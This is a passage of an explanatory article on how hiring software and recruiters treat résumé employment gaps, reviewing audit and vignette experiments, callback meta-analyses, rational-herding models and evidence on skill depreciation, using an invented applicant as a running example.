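# How learned hiring models treat résumé gaps and career interruptions

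## Résumé gaps and the software that reads them

An employment gap is a period without paid work that shows in the dates of a résumé. Layoffs, childcare, illness, study and prison all leave gaps, and many employers hold them against applicants. Software now often processes a résumé before any recruiter opens it. A screener is any system that filters, scores or ranks applications before a person decides. Screeners range from one-line rules to large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A gap penalty occurs when a gap lowers an applicant's score or chance of advancing even though the qualifications are otherwise the same.

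Joanne Pruitt, an invented applicant, applies for a payroll job in December 2026. Her résumé lists a payroll job at a hospital from March 2016 to June 2023 and a bookkeeping job at a building firm from July 2025 to the present. She spent the two years between those jobs looking after her father, who had had a stroke, but the résumé does not mention this. She uploads the file to the employer's careers page, and it goes into an applicant tracking system, the database employers use to store applications and move them through the stages of hiring. A parser extracts the text and sorts it into fields for employer, job title, start date and end date.

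The résumé data has no field for gaps, so the software has to calculate each one by subtracting the end date of one job from the start date of the next, and its accuracy depends on those dates. If Pruitt had written "2016–2023" and "2025–present", as many people do, her gap could be anything from one year to nearly three. If the parser missed the bookkeeping job, she would appear to be still out of work after more than three years.

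### Kinds of gap and who has them

Pruitt has a past gap, one that was followed by another job. A current gap is still running when the person applies. One reason to distinguish the two is what economists call rational herding. *Not a Lucky Break?* (D'hert, Lippens and Baert, 2024) explains that recruiters may take a long time out of work as a sign that other employers have already turned the person down. A past gap raises that suspicion much less, because an employer has since hired the person.

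Her résumé also doesn't explain the gap, though one line about her father would. Someone whose gap came from a prison sentence or a psychiatric illness has good reason to leave out an explanation, so its absence is weak evidence of anything.

Gaps also differ in their cause. Labour economists divide people without work into the unemployed, who are looking for a job, and the inactive, who are not. D'hert and colleagues further divide the inactive into people in education or training, people caring for family, the long-term ill, early retirees and the "discouraged", who have stopped looking because they think there are no jobs to find. *Hidden Workers* (2021), a report by Fuller, Raman and colleagues from Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture, adds people who have been in prison and people who moved for a partner's job, such as the spouses of soldiers posted elsewhere.

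Whether the reason for a gap should matter to an employer depends on the theory. Under human capital theory, skills fade with disuse, so two years of nursing a parent should count the same as two years of job-hunting, and only training is an exception. According to signalling theory, employers treat the reason as a clue to things they cannot observe, such as motivation or reliability, so they judge each reason differently. Screening software that has only the dates can at best apply the first theory, and it will still misjudge applicants who spent the gap in training.

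It is hard to say how many people have a résumé gap. Official unemployment figures describe a person's situation in one month, not their work history. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts people as unemployed if they have no job, have looked for one in the past four weeks and are available to start. Pruitt did not meet that definition while she was nursing her father and does not meet it now.

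The nearest estimate comes from Fuller and colleagues, who used US population survey data from March 2020. They put the number of "hidden workers" at 27.4 million. These are people who want work or more hours, or would take them in the right circumstances, and whom hiring processes tend to miss. But 63% of them had part-time jobs and may have no gap. The other 37%, about 10 million, were not working. That figure omits everyone whose gap had already ended, so the number of Americans with a visible gap must be larger, though the estimate doesn't show by how much.

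There is better evidence that gaps are more common in some groups than in others. D'hert and colleagues, citing earlier research, note that men have fewer career breaks than women. The pandemic widened the difference. Fuller and colleagues report that by February 2021, 2.5 million women had dropped out of the US working population, compared with 1.8 million men. They also surveyed hidden workers without paid work, of whom 39% in the United States and 33% in the United Kingdom gave a disability or mental health problem as the reason. In Germany only 16% did, and 49% said they had retired. These respondents are not a sample of everyone with a gap, but the pattern raises the concern that a gap can act as a proxy for sex or disability.

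### Four kinds of screener

The oldest and simplest kind is the fixed filter. A recruiter sets a rule, such as "reject if out of work more than six months", and the program compares the computed number with the threshold. Pruitt's result depends on the exact wording, since a rule about time since the last job would pass her because she has a job, but a rule about any gap longer than six months would reject her regardless of the rest of her résumé. Fuller and colleagues call this a "negative" criterion, meaning an attribute the résumé must not have, while an "affirmative" criterion is one it must have, such as a skill or licence. No recruiter sees the rejected application, even if it meets every requirement of the job. The rule's one merit is that anyone with access to the settings can find and delete it.

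A model trained on past decisions contains no such line. Its developer pairs each old application with an outcome, such as "was interviewed" or "was hired", which serves as the training label. An algorithm then looks for the feature weights that best reproduce those outcomes. The features may include years of experience, months since the last job and length of the longest gap. If recruiters in the old data passed over people with gaps, the weight on gap length can be negative, and Pruitt then loses points for her 24-month gap even though nobody decided that she should. Removing the gap feature may not fix this, because the model can recover much of the same information from graduation year and total years worked.

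A text-similarity ranker does no arithmetic with dates. It measures how closely the wording of a résumé resembles the wording of the job advertisement and sorts applicants by the result. In the simplest version the program turns each document into a list of word counts, a vector, and computes the cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the vectors for the advertisement and the résumé, a · b measures their overlap, and |a| and |b| are their lengths. Suppose the advertisement has 20 different words and Pruitt's résumé has 100, each occurring once, and they share 12. The similarity is 12 / √(20 × 100), or 0.268. She then adds a line about caring for her father, with ten new words that don't occur in the advertisement. The overlap stays at 12 but the résumé gets longer, so explaining the gap lowers the similarity to 12 / √(20 × 110), or 0.256. The gap itself also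 lowers the similarity, because two more years in payroll would have given her more of the advertisement's vocabulary, such as the name of a newer software package. Many current rankers get their vectors from a neural network instead of counting words, which makes the effect of such a line harder to predict.

With a language model, the employer or vendor writes a prompt that contains the job advertisement, the résumé and an instruction such as "rate this candidate's fit from 0 to 100". The model may or may not use the dates in the résumé. An instruction to "prefer candidates with stable, recent experience" amounts to a rule against gaps. The model can also penalize gaps when the prompt does not mention them, because its training text includes a great deal of career advice saying that gaps look bad. Unlike a six-month rule or a word count, however, a language model can take account of a stated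 reason for a gap.

Employers often run several of these tools in sequence. In the systems that Fuller and colleagues describe, a filter first removes applicants who don't meet hard requirements, and the software then ranks the rest. Ranking with a well-designed language model therefore doesn't help applicants whom a fixed rule has already removed.

### How many employers use them

In *Hidden Workers*, Fuller and colleagues found that 48% of employers filtered out applicants for "middle-skills" jobs, roughly those that do not require a bachelor's degree, if the résumé showed a gap of more than six months. This figure, the best known on gap filters, comes from a survey in January and February 2020 of 2,275 executives, about 750 each in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany.

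The 48% covers only employers whose recruitment software ranks or filters applicants at the first stage. Across the three countries, 63% of employers had recruitment software of this kind, and it appears that 94% of those used it to filter or rank middle-skills applicants. Multiplying the three shares gives about 28% of all surveyed employers filtering out applicants for a gap. Fuller told the Harvard Gazette (2021) that "half the companies in the United States" had such a filter, which the survey does not support. It does support the claim that automatic rejection for a gap was ordinary practice in 2020. Of the executives with such software, 94% believed that it screened out middle-skills candidates who could have done the job.

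Surveys from 2025 instead measure whether employers use AI. SHRM, the US association of human resources professionals, surveyed 1,908 of them in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. Of these, 39% worked in organizations that used AI in human resources, and 27% reported its use in recruiting. Recruiting includes writing advertisements and scheduling interviews, so at most 27% worked in organizations that used AI for screening. German figures are lower. *Zunehmender KI-Einsatz in der Arbeitswelt*, a discussion paper from the Weizenbaum Institute, reports that 18% of the establishments it surveyed in 2025 regularly used AI somewhere in human resources, and another 7% were running pilots. The staffing company Randstad (2025) surveyed 538 German HR managers with the ifo Institute. Among firms that use AI in recruiting, 70% use it to write job advertisements, 33% to analyse résumés or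 questionnaires, and 31% to make a first selection of applicants. The two German surveys have different samples, but combining them suggests that perhaps one German firm in twenty uses AI to make a first selection.

Some surveys report much higher numbers. Resume Genius, which sells résumé-writing tools, reports that 87% of the 1,500 US hiring managers and hiring team members it surveyed use AI somewhere in recruitment, and 58% use it to screen résumés. The survey counted individuals rather than organizations, and someone who had only tried out a chatbot could count as a user.

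The share of applications screened by AI matters more to an applicant than the share of employers that use AI screening. It is probably also much higher, because large employers use AI more and receive more applications. In SHRM's survey, 60% of the largest organizations had AI in human resources, against 33% of small ones. In Randstad's, among firms that recruit with AI, 47% of large ones and 23% of small ones used it to analyse résumés. A fixed six-month filter needs no AI, so these surveys may not count it.

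### How researchers measure the response to a gap

Long-term unemployed people in the *Hidden Workers* survey reported an average of 44 applications over five years but only 1.2 full-time job offers. These figures don't show how much the gap itself mattered, because these applicants may also have had fewer qualifications, applied for scarcer jobs or lived where work was harder to find. Researchers isolate the effect of the gap with experiments, mostly of two types.

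An audit study tests employers without their knowledge. The researchers write fictitious applications that match in education, skills and experience and differ in employment history, send them to real vacancies and wait. A positive reply is a callback. Some studies count only invitations to interview, while others accept any encouraging response, including a request for more information. D’hert, Baert and Lippens (2024), in *Unemployment, Inactivity, and Hiring Chances*, pooled experiments of this type with nearly 67,000 fictitious applicants in seven countries. Their measure is a ratio:

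callback ratio = (callbacks to unemployed applicants / applications from them) ÷ (callbacks to employed applicants / applications from them)

If 12 of 150 unemployed applicants and 15 of 150 employed applicants hear back, the rates are 8% and 10%, and the ratio is 0.8. A ratio below 1 means employers favoured the applicants with jobs.

The audit study's strength is that it records what employers do when filling a real vacancy, but it cannot show why they do it. It usually cannot show who made the decision either, because a fictitious résumé goes through the employer's software like any other, and a lack of response may come from a recruiter or from a six-month rule. Coverage is also uneven. D'hert and colleagues found so little research on inactive applicants that they restricted the pooled calculation to the unemployed, which leaves out carers like Pruitt.

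In a vignette experiment, recruiters know that they are taking part in research and rate short invented profiles. Researchers give up the realism of an actual vacancy but can ask about the reasons behind the ratings. For *Not a Lucky Break?*, D'hert and colleagues recruited 163 professionals in Flanders through the email addresses on job advertisements. Each received a description of one of eight jobs, from order picker to architect, and five candidate profiles. The profiles varied at random in the candidate's sex, the reason for being out of work (unemployment, training, care, illness or discouragement) and the time out of work, from 1 to 36 months. Recruiters scored how likely they were to interview and to hire each person. They then answered eleven further questions about the candidate, on matters such as motivation, reliability and fading skills, so that researchers could see what recruiters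 infer from a gap.

People who know they are in a study may give the respectable answer. The researchers tested for this tendency with a standard questionnaire, and removing the highest scorers left the main results unchanged. The experiment's design makes it less useful to someone building a screener in two ways. Every profile stated the reason for the time out of work, so the experiment did not test unexplained gaps. All five candidates had also been out of work, so the results can rank the reasons against each other but not compare them with an unbroken career.

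## How employers respond to gaps: the experiments

Applicants who have been out of work for more than a year get between a fifth and just over a quarter fewer callbacks than similar applicants with jobs. The evidence of a penalty is much weaker for shorter gaps and for gaps that ended in another job. These experiments provide the human baseline for judging screening models, since many of those models are trained on the decisions of recruiters like those tested.

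### Where single studies disagree

Kroft, Lange and Notowidigdo (2013) ran the audit study that later researchers most often try to reproduce. They applied for administrative, customer service and sales jobs in the United States on behalf of applicants aged 21 to 33. According to D'hert and colleagues' summary, unemployed applicants got slightly more callbacks than employed ones during about the first three months of unemployment and substantially fewer after that. Callbacks stopped falling after about eight months.

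Eriksson and Rooth (2014) found that the penalty for unemployment began later in Sweden. Applicants who had been out of work for nine months heard back less often, but only for jobs with low or medium skill requirements. Shorter spells of unemployment made no difference.

In *Factors Determining Callbacks to Job Applications by the Unemployed* (2015), Farber, Silverman and von Wachter found no effect of the length of unemployment on callbacks. Between 2012 and 2014, they applied for office jobs in eight US cities with résumés for fictitious college-educated women in their thirties to fifties.

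Age was an obvious suspect, because Kroft and colleagues had used much younger applicants. There is also a theoretical reason to expect age to matter. Suppose an employer treats each item on a résumé as a noisy clue to the applicant's quality and gives the more precise clues more weight. The weight on the gap is then:

weight of the gap = precision of the gap as a clue ÷ total precision of all the clues

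Precision here is the inverse of the variance, so a noisier clue gets less weight. If the gap is one of four equally precise clues on a résumé, it gets a quarter of the weight, and if it is one of ten, it gets a tenth. A 50-year-old's résumé has more jobs on it than a 25-year-old's, so the same gap should hurt the older applicant less.

In 2017, Farber, Herbst and colleagues tested this for *Whom Do Employers Want?* (2018). They returned to the same eight cities with applicants aged 22 to 61 and sent four résumés, several hours apart, to each of 2,122 job advertisements. They counted any encouraging reply as a callback.

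| Weeks out of work | Résumés sent | Callback rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,370 | 11.0% |
| 4 | 1,768 | 11.8% |
| 12 | 1,632 | 12.3% |
| 24 | 1,083 | 11.9% |
| 52 | 1,635 | 9.1% |

The differences among the first four rows are no larger than chance would produce. The 52-week rate is about 22% below the average of the others. The drop also appears when applicants compete for a single job. Among advertisements that produced exactly one callback, 16% of the 52-week applicants got it, compared with 24% to 30% of the applicants with shorter spells.

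Callbacks were lowest at 52 weeks in every age group, and the researchers found little sign that the effect of a gap varied with age. Age therefore did not explain why the earlier studies disagreed, and the researchers concluded that they could not reconcile them.

### Pooling the audit studies

D'hert and colleagues reviewed 28 studies, of which 86% found at least some unfavourable treatment of the unemployed. In about half, the result depended on conditions such as how long the applicant had been unemployed or the type of job. The researchers then combined the audit studies, which gave them 90 comparisons between unemployed and employed applicants.

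| Time out of work | Difference in callbacks, unadjusted | Difference in callbacks, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 months | +8% (−5% to +24%) | +17% (+9% to +25%) |
| 7 to 12 months | −7% (−17% to +4%) | −11% |
| 13 to 18 months | −21% (−39% to +3%) | −21% (−34% to −6%) |
| 19 to 36 months | −28% (−45% to −7%) | −27% (−41% to −10%) |

The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals, and one that includes zero is compatible with no effect. The adjusted figures account for differences between the studies in the local unemployment rate, the definition of a callback, the region, the year, and the applicants' sex and age. The adjusted figure for 7 to 12 months is just short of statistical significance.

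If employed applicants get ten callbacks from 100 applications, those who have been out of work for 15 months get about eight, and those out for two years get about seven. For comparison, an earlier meta-analysis of hiring discrimination found that ethnic minorities got 29% fewer callbacks on average.

The 17% advantage for short spells of unemployment is the only figure in the table that also excludes outliers. Without these adjustments it falls to 8%, which could be due to chance. It seems safest to conclude that a spell of up to six months does no harm. If the advantage is real, the likely reason is that an unemployed person can start immediately.

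The penalty for the longest spells is also somewhat uncertain. Small studies often reach publication only when they find large effects. When D'hert and colleagues applied one statistical correction for this, the penalty at 19 to 36 months disappeared, with a corrected range of −5% to +21%. They give the correction little weight because many of the small estimates come from a single large experiment, which Kroft and colleagues split by length of unemployment. That is reasonable, but the numbering of the comparisons suggests that this experiment supplied at least 36 of the 90, so the pooled results depend heavily on young Americans applying for office, service and sales jobs.

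All these figures come from the 2024 working paper. D'hert and colleagues published the study in *Socio-Economic Review* in 2026, and a university summary of the published article describes the same pattern, with no harm up to six months and a significant penalty that emerges after about twelve months and grows.

#### Do six-month filters show up in the results?

The pooled results fit poorly with the survey evidence on automatic filters. The *Hidden Workers* figures imply that about 28% of employers rejected middle-skills applicants for a gap of more than six months. If the other 72% ignored gaps, applicants out of work for 7 to 12 months would get about 28% fewer callbacks. The unadjusted estimate is 7% fewer, and the upper end of its interval is 17%.

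One possible reason is timing, since 17 of the 28 studies began collecting data before 2016 and the survey dates from 2020. The audits may also have missed many of the employers that use filters. On one of the two job boards in the 2017 experiment, for example, résumés went straight to the employer's email address.

The 2017 results show no change up to 24 weeks and a drop by 52. A filter would produce roughly this pattern, but so would recruiters who begin to worry after eight or nine months, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

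#### The state of the labour market

Many economists expect gaps to matter less in a recession, when good workers lose their jobs too. Shi and Wang (2022) found some support for this in a vignette experiment. Recruiters penalized unemployed candidates in Switzerland, where unemployment was low, but not in Greece, where it was high.

The pooled audits offer some evidence that long unemployment hurts applicants more in tight labour markets, but it depends on a few unusual comparisons. The estimates of D'hert and colleagues imply that each extra month out of work lowers callbacks by about 3.7% when the unemployment rate is 5%, but by only 0.8% when it is 10%. When the researchers removed the outliers, the estimated effect of the unemployment rate on this penalty shrank by nearly three quarters and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The summary of the published article still reports a larger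 penalty in tight labour markets, but on the working paper's evidence, that claim is much less secure than the finding that longer unemployment lowers callbacks.

Other conditions may also affect the penalty, though the evidence for each comes from one or two studies. Trzebiatowski and colleagues (2020) found that long-term unemployed Americans got fewer interview requests than the short-term unemployed only in places without a law against discrimination by unemployment status. Pedulla (2018) found an unemployment penalty for white applicants but not for Black applicants. His unemployed applicants also had a year less experience than the employed ones, which may explain some of that penalty.

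### Gaps that ended in another job

The pooled figures describe people who are still out of work, so they don't describe Joanne Pruitt, whose two-year gap ended in July 2025.

Seven of the 28 studies tested past gaps. The three audit studies among them, from Sweden, the United States and China, found no penalty once the applicant had found another job, but the four laboratory experiments did. D'hert and colleagues suggest that the laboratory participants realized that past unemployment was a focus of the study and so gave it more weight. This is plausible because an invented profile may have only a few lines, including the gap. A recruiter with many real résumés to read may not notice a gap from several years ago, or may reason that a later employer has already taken the risk of hiring the applicant.

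Geography could also be part of the explanation. Three of the four laboratory experiments used Swiss recruiters, and none of the three audits took place in Switzerland. One of those three experiments also included Greek recruiters, who did not penalize past gaps. The fourth laboratory experiment concerned career breaks during the pandemic among applicants for US hospitality jobs.

The audits are the better guide for judging a screener because the vacancies were real. A screener that takes points off Pruitt for the years 2023 to 2025 is harsher than the employers in the audits were.

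A later job doesn't always help, though. In the 2017 experiment by Farber and colleagues, about two thirds of the résumés listed a new job that began in the month of the application. The 52-week figure in the first table therefore mixes current gaps with gaps that had only just ended. The callback rate was 12.6% for applicants who were still unemployed, 10.8% for those who had just started a similar office job, and 10.2% for those who had just started in a shop or restaurant. The difference appeared only in applications for the more skilled office jobs.

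The researchers suggest that employers expect someone with a job to be harder or more expensive to recruit. In their earlier study, which also found that a low-level job reduced callbacks, Farber and colleagues raised the possibility that personnel departments may screen résumés mechanically and reject people whose most recent job doesn't match the vacancy. If so, a badly designed screener could reject people for taking whatever work they could find. Pruitt has been in her bookkeeping job for 17 months, so she is in a better position than someone who started this month, but the audits don't establish how long someone must hold a job to avoid the drop in callbacks.

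### Training, care, illness and discouragement

The pooled audits cover only the unemployed. D'hert and colleagues compared other reasons for being out of work in the vignette experiment, in which 163 Flemish recruiters rated each candidate's chances from 0 to 10. The researchers treated one point as ten percentage points. The table compares each group with unemployed candidates who had been out of work for the same length of time.

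| Reason for the gap | Chance of an interview | Chance of being hired |
|---|---|---|
| Education or training | +14.8 points | +16.4 points |
| Care of family | +10.1 points | +10.7 points |
| Illness | +1.3 points | +3.0 points |
| Discouragement | −12.2 points | −8.7 points |

The differences for illness are small enough to be due to chance, so the ranking is training, then care, then illness and unemployment tied, then discouragement. D'hert and colleagues report the same order in the version published in *Labour Economics* in 2026.

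Here too, each additional month of a gap lowered the chance of an interview by 0.56 points on average, or nearly seven points over a year. The exception was training breaks, whose length made almost no difference to the ratings, while unemployed candidates fell further behind with every month. The claim in the working paper's introduction that longer training breaks improve a candidate's chances overstates this result.

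This experiment had no candidates with unbroken careers. D’hert, El Haj and Baert (2025), in *Couldn’t Care Less?*, included some in a second experiment, in which 260 Flemish recruiters rated 1,300 profiles for nine jobs ranging from kitchen worker to software developer. Candidates with a care gap of less than a year scored 7.9 points lower on the chance of an interview than those who had worked continuously, and unemployed candidates with a gap of the same length scored 17.5 points lower. Gaps of one to three years lowered scores by a further 5.2 points, and gaps of more than three years by a further 9.0. Scores did not clearly differ by whether candidates had cared for a sick child, a partner, a parent or a foster child, or had stayed at home to raise children.

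These estimates add up to a penalty of about 13 points for a candidate who states that she spent two years looking after her father. But vignette experiments probably exaggerate gap penalties. The same recruiters took 17.5 points off candidates who had been unemployed for less than a year, whereas the audits found no harm in the first six months of unemployment and only a modest, uncertain effect in the next six. Vignette experiments are therefore more useful for ranking the reasons for a gap than for measuring the penalty.

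#### Do employers prefer carers to the unemployed?

Weisshaar (2018) found the opposite ranking in the United States, using an audit study and a survey experiment. The fictional applicants were college-educated parents seeking professional and managerial jobs. Unemployed parents got fewer interview invitations than employed parents, and parents who had left work to look after their children got the fewest.

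The wording of the Flemish profiles does not seem to explain the difference. The first experiment described the gap as care for "children or other family members", which could suggest a family emergency, while the parents in Weisshaar's study had chosen to stay at home. But the second Flemish experiment included stay-at-home parents as a separate group, and recruiters did not rate their chances significantly lower than those of other carers. The country, the type of job and the method remain possible explanations.

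Whether recruiters know they are being studied may matter most. Two other audits included carers. Tomlin (2022) sent applications from mothers to US employers with office vacancies, and Kristal and colleagues (2023) included carers in a British trial of a redesigned résumé. In both, carers did about as well as the unemployed. None of the three audits found that employers preferred carers to the unemployed. That preference has appeared only when recruiters knew they were taking part in research, and it is easy to express sympathy for carers when there is no job to fill. However, all of these studies that included employed applicants found that carers did worse than the employed.

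The evidence on whether applicants should explain a gap is also mixed. Applicants in the British and US audits gained nothing by giving a reason. But Norlander and colleagues (2020) tested short spells of unemployment among US accountants and found that the penalty disappeared when the applicant had lost the job for reasons beyond their control, such as the employer going out of business. Mentioning her father's stroke might help Pruitt with some employers, but these experiments are not strong evidence that it would.

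#### Men and women

Some researchers expect employers to judge men's gaps more harshly, because fewer men have them. In Weisshaar's 2018 study, according to the review by D'hert and colleagues, fathers who had left work for family reasons fared worst. In the first Flemish experiment, men scored 2.6 points lower than women on the likelihood of an interview, a difference that could be due to chance, and 3.4 points lower on the likelihood of being hired, which probably wasn't. Because every candidate in that experiment had been out of work, it can't show whether the result reflects a harsher view of men's gaps or a general preference for women.

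The same experiment is also weak evidence against a special penalty for fathers, since a care gap appeared to harm men less than women. The second Flemish experiment found no effect of sex on the ratings, and neither did a later survey experiment by Weisshaar (2021). Across their review, D'hert and colleagues found no consistent difference in how employers treat men's and women's unemployment. In one exception, Maurer-Fazio and Wang (2018) found that employers in China penalized unemployed married women but favoured unemployed single women.

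### What employers read into a gap

Researchers have mainly tested three explanations for the penalty: employers may think that applicants' skills have faded, that they lack motivation, or that other employers have already rejected them. The first Flemish experiment included questions for recruiters about all three.

Recruiters thought that carers had lost fewer skills than the unemployed and that discouraged candidates had fallen further behind on technology. Yet if fading skills had been their only worry, only training would have changed the ratings. Motivation ratings were in the same order as the hiring ratings. On the 0-to-10 scale, people in training scored 1.6 points above the unemployed, carers 1.1 above and the formerly ill 0.8 above, while the discouraged scored 1.3 below.

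Beliefs about rejection varied even more. Recruiters thought that people in training (2.5 points lower) and carers (1.6 points lower) were much less likely than the unemployed to have been turned down often. This fits rational herding. Oberholzer-Gee (2008) found similar reasoning among Swiss employers, who were reluctant to interview the long-term unemployed because they assumed that a productive person would already have found work.

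Illness is an exception to the pattern. Recruiters rated people who had been ill above the unemployed on motivation, self-discipline and reliability, yet gave them no significantly better chance of an interview. D'hert and colleagues suspect that employers worry about the cost of future health problems.

Recruiters' main worry about carers seems to be availability. In the second Flemish experiment, they rated carers 1.1 points lower on availability than continuously employed candidates, about the same as the unemployed. Carers were marked down less than the unemployed on commitment and skills, and their competence ratings were not significantly lower than those of continuously employed candidates. Recruiters also rated carers as warmer than the continuously employed.

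These ratings show what recruiters think of people with gaps, but not which belief lowers their chances. A recruiter who has already decided against someone may rate that person lower on everything. The ratings also don't show whether the beliefs are accurate.

Experiments that add reassuring information at random come closer to showing cause and effect. D'hert and colleagues added a line to some profiles saying that the candidate was flexible or adapted well to change. This reduced the penalty for carers but did not eliminate it, and it did not help the unemployed. Weisshaar (2021) gave members of the US public information about candidates' past performance and social skills, which reduced the penalty for the unemployed but not for parents who had left work. Employers appear to doubt the ability of the unemployed and the availability of carers, and reassurance seems to help only when it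 addresses the doubt they have about that group.

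## What a gap can tell about future work

There is little evidence that gaps predict poor work. Researchers have measured a loss of skill during time away from teaching, but two analyses that followed people after they were hired found that those with more time out of work performed about as well as the rest. Recruiters' untested doubts are not enough basis for deciding how a screener should treat a gap.

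### Fading skills, existing traits and earlier rejections

Recruiters' three main worries about gaps can also be read as claims about applicants: their skills have faded, a trait they already had caused the gap, or other employers have rejected them.

For Joanne Pruitt, only faded skills would be a reason for concern. Her father's stroke is not evidence about her ability, and she spent those years nursing him, so the gap doesn't suggest that other employers turned her down.

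### How rejection feeds on itself

A rejection is informative only if the employer learned something about the applicant before deciding. *Information Externalities in the Labour Market and the Duration of Unemployment* (Lockwood, 1991) models a labour market in which firms give applicants an imperfect test and hire only those who pass. Able workers leave unemployment sooner, so the less able make up a growing share of those still looking. Firms then profit from refusing anyone who has been unemployed for longer than a certain time.

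Suppose 100 strong and 100 weak applicants start looking for work on the same day. Each month, employers interview everyone still looking and hire 40% of the strong applicants and 20% of the weak ones. After three months, 22 strong and 51 weak applicants remain, so 30% of those still looking are strong. After twelve months, only 3% are.

Now suppose that all employers stop interviewing people who have been out of work for three months. Nobody learns more about the remaining 73, and none of them finds a job. After twelve months, 30% of them are still strong, but an employer who assumes they spent those twelve months failing interviews will estimate 3%. Each rejection also lengthens the gap that the next employer sees. If many employers use the same screener, a single rule can produce many rejections that look like independent judgments.

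How long people have been unemployed can decide who gets hired, even when all the applicants are acceptable. In *Ranking, Unemployment Duration and Wages* (1990), Blanchard and Diamond compared firms that choose at random among such applicants with firms that always take the one who has been unemployed for the shortest time. Firms fill the same number of vacancies either way, but under the second rule, people who aren't hired early keep losing to the more recently unemployed.

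Lockwood found that even firms that reason correctly set the limit too low, giving up on people sooner than would be best for the economy as a whole. In an earlier working paper, Lockwood wrote that when a firm tests its applicants, one side effect is to lower the average productivity of the people left for other firms to hire.

#### How much harm it does

Jarosch and Pilossoph (2018), in *Statistical Discrimination and Duration Dependence in the Job Finding Rate*, concluded that employers' use of unemployment length harms applicants less than the fall in callbacks suggests. In their model, an interview costs the employer money and reveals the applicant's ability. They fitted the model to US data, including the callback rates from the experiment by Kroft and colleagues, and simulated a market in which employers ignored the length of unemployment. The long-term unemployed got almost twice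 as many interviews but found jobs only 3% faster.

The reason is that a good hire is worth far more than an interview costs, so employers in the model skip an interview only when they are fairly sure it would fail. When employers ignored how long applicants had been unemployed, long-term unemployment fell by less than 8% in the simpler version of the model and by around 20% in a version that added fading skills and competition between applicants. In both, strong candidates who happen to stay out of work for a long time are hurt most.

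This result gives little support for using a six-month filter, because it depends on employers weighing the cost of an interview against the chance of a good hire, and a fixed filter skips that step.

Records of real job searches suggest a larger effect. *Duration Dependence in Finding a Job* (Lalive, Osikominu and colleagues, 2026) uses diaries from 2012 and 2013 in which Swiss people on unemployment benefits had to list their applications and the results. They cover more than 600,000 applications by about 15,000 people. The share of applications that led to an interview fell from 5% in the first month of unemployment to 2.5% after a year. Once the researchers adjusted for characteristics such as work history, it fell only to 3.5%, so about two fifths of the decline reflected measured differences between applicants, many of which also appear on a résumé.

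The share of interviews that led to a job offer rose slightly as unemployment lengthened, from 20% to 25% or more. If long unemployment reliably indicated a hidden weakness, one might expect interviews to expose it and offers to become rarer. Lalive and colleagues explain the rise differently: only employers with lower requirements still interview the long-term unemployed. Alternatively, recruiters may have demanded a stronger application from these people before inviting them, which would mean the recruiters were too strict. The offer rate alone cannot show which explanation is right.

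Using their own model, Lalive and colleagues attribute 39% of the fall in the job-finding rate to differences between people who find work quickly and those who don't. They attribute the other 61% to the time out of work itself: 26% because employers make fewer offers and 35% because job seekers send fewer applications as their chances decline. Jarosch and Pilossoph attribute less than 10% of the fall in the United States to employers' reluctance to interview. The two models make different assumptions, notably about whether job seekers become discouraged, so the size of the effect remains unsettled.

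### Do skills fade?

Simply comparing people with and without time out of work cannot show whether that time makes them less productive, because less productive people get fewer offers and so spend more time out of work anyway. *Human Capital Depreciation and Returns to Experience* (Dinerstein, Megalokonomou and Yannelis, 2020) avoids this problem by studying Greek teachers. Anyone who earned an education degree in Greece before 2011 was entitled to a public school post but had to join a waiting list ordered by graduation date. That date depended partly on accidents such as the timing of an oral exam. As a result, some people waited much longer than others who graduated in the same month, for reasons unrelated to their ability.

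The researchers measured the teachers' performance by their students' national exam results. Each extra year a teacher had spent without formal employment lowered students' scores by 0.05 standard deviations and their chance of getting into university by 1.8 percentage points.

Part of that loss comes from experience the teachers never gained. In data for whole school districts, an extra year out lowered scores by 0.068 standard deviations, or by 0.044 when the researchers held experience constant, so missing experience accounts for about a third of the loss. A screener that awards points for years of experience already gives an applicant fewer points for the missing years. If it also deducts points for the whole effect of the gap, it counts the missing experience twice.

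Dinerstein and colleagues estimate that the skills of inexperienced teachers in Greece fade by 4.3% a year while they wait for a post. Their estimate for a group of mainly more experienced teachers is 17.2%, but it is less precise. They list earlier estimates by other economists that range from 6% to 31%, partly because each model defines the loss differently. Some of the Greek teachers may have worked informally while they waited, so the loss from complete inactivity could be larger.

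Evidence is mixed on whether general skills decline during time out of work. *Time out of Work and Skill Depreciation* (Edin and Gustavsson, 2008) used reading tests that Swedish adults took in 1994 and 1998, and found that a full year without work was associated with a drop of five percentiles in the skill distribution. *Skill Depreciation during Unemployment* (Cohen, Johnston and Lindner, 2025) found no decline in a wide range of cognitive and other skills during unemployment, either among Germans or in a group of Americans. The Germans' chances of finding work and their pay in the next job did fall, and depression and loneliness rose.

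One possible reason for the disagreement is that the Swedish study covered everyone without a job, including people who weren't looking for one. A worsening illness, for example, could lower a person's test score and also end their employment. The newer study is more relevant to job seekers and suggests that employers have little reason to expect unemployment to erode general abilities. The Greek results show that job-specific skills can still fade.

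### How people with gaps perform once hired

Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who tested language models' opinions on workplace questions in *BiasLab*, say they know of no published study establishing whether people with gaps perform as well as others once hired. At least one company has made a direct comparison, though not in a journal. Bloomberg News' *Long-term jobless are strong hires* (2014) describes an analysis by Evolv, a firm that helped large companies assess and manage hourly workers, of data on almost 20,000 entry-level call-centre agents at six US employers. About 14% of the agents had not held a full-time job in the five years before they applied.

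Evolv found no statistically significant difference between these agents and the rest in average transaction time, customer satisfaction, supervisors' evaluations or the share of the day spent at their desks. The long-term unemployed also did no worse when the analysts left out people who had recently been in school. The smaller group contained roughly 2,800 people, so the analysis would very likely have detected a large difference.

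The comparison has weaknesses. Some of the 14% may have had part-time jobs throughout. More importantly, all the agents had been hired, and employers may have accepted people with long gaps only if they were impressive in other ways. Equal performance among hires therefore doesn't prove that applicants with gaps are as good as those without. It does suggest that, for this kind of job, employers could use other information to identify good workers among the long-term unemployed.

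Sajjadiani, Sojourner and colleagues (2019) included the gap as a predictor in *Using Machine Learning to Translate Applicant Work History into Predictors of Performance*. They used 16,071 applications for teaching jobs in Minneapolis from 2007 to 2013 and followed the 2,225 people hired. Because they could measure outcomes only for people who were hired, they applied a statistical correction based on the competition each applicant had faced.

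To measure the relevance of past jobs, the researchers matched each one to an occupation in O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that rates occupations on many characteristics. They then calculated how far the occupation was from teaching:

distance = √Σ(rating for teaching − rating for the past occupation)²

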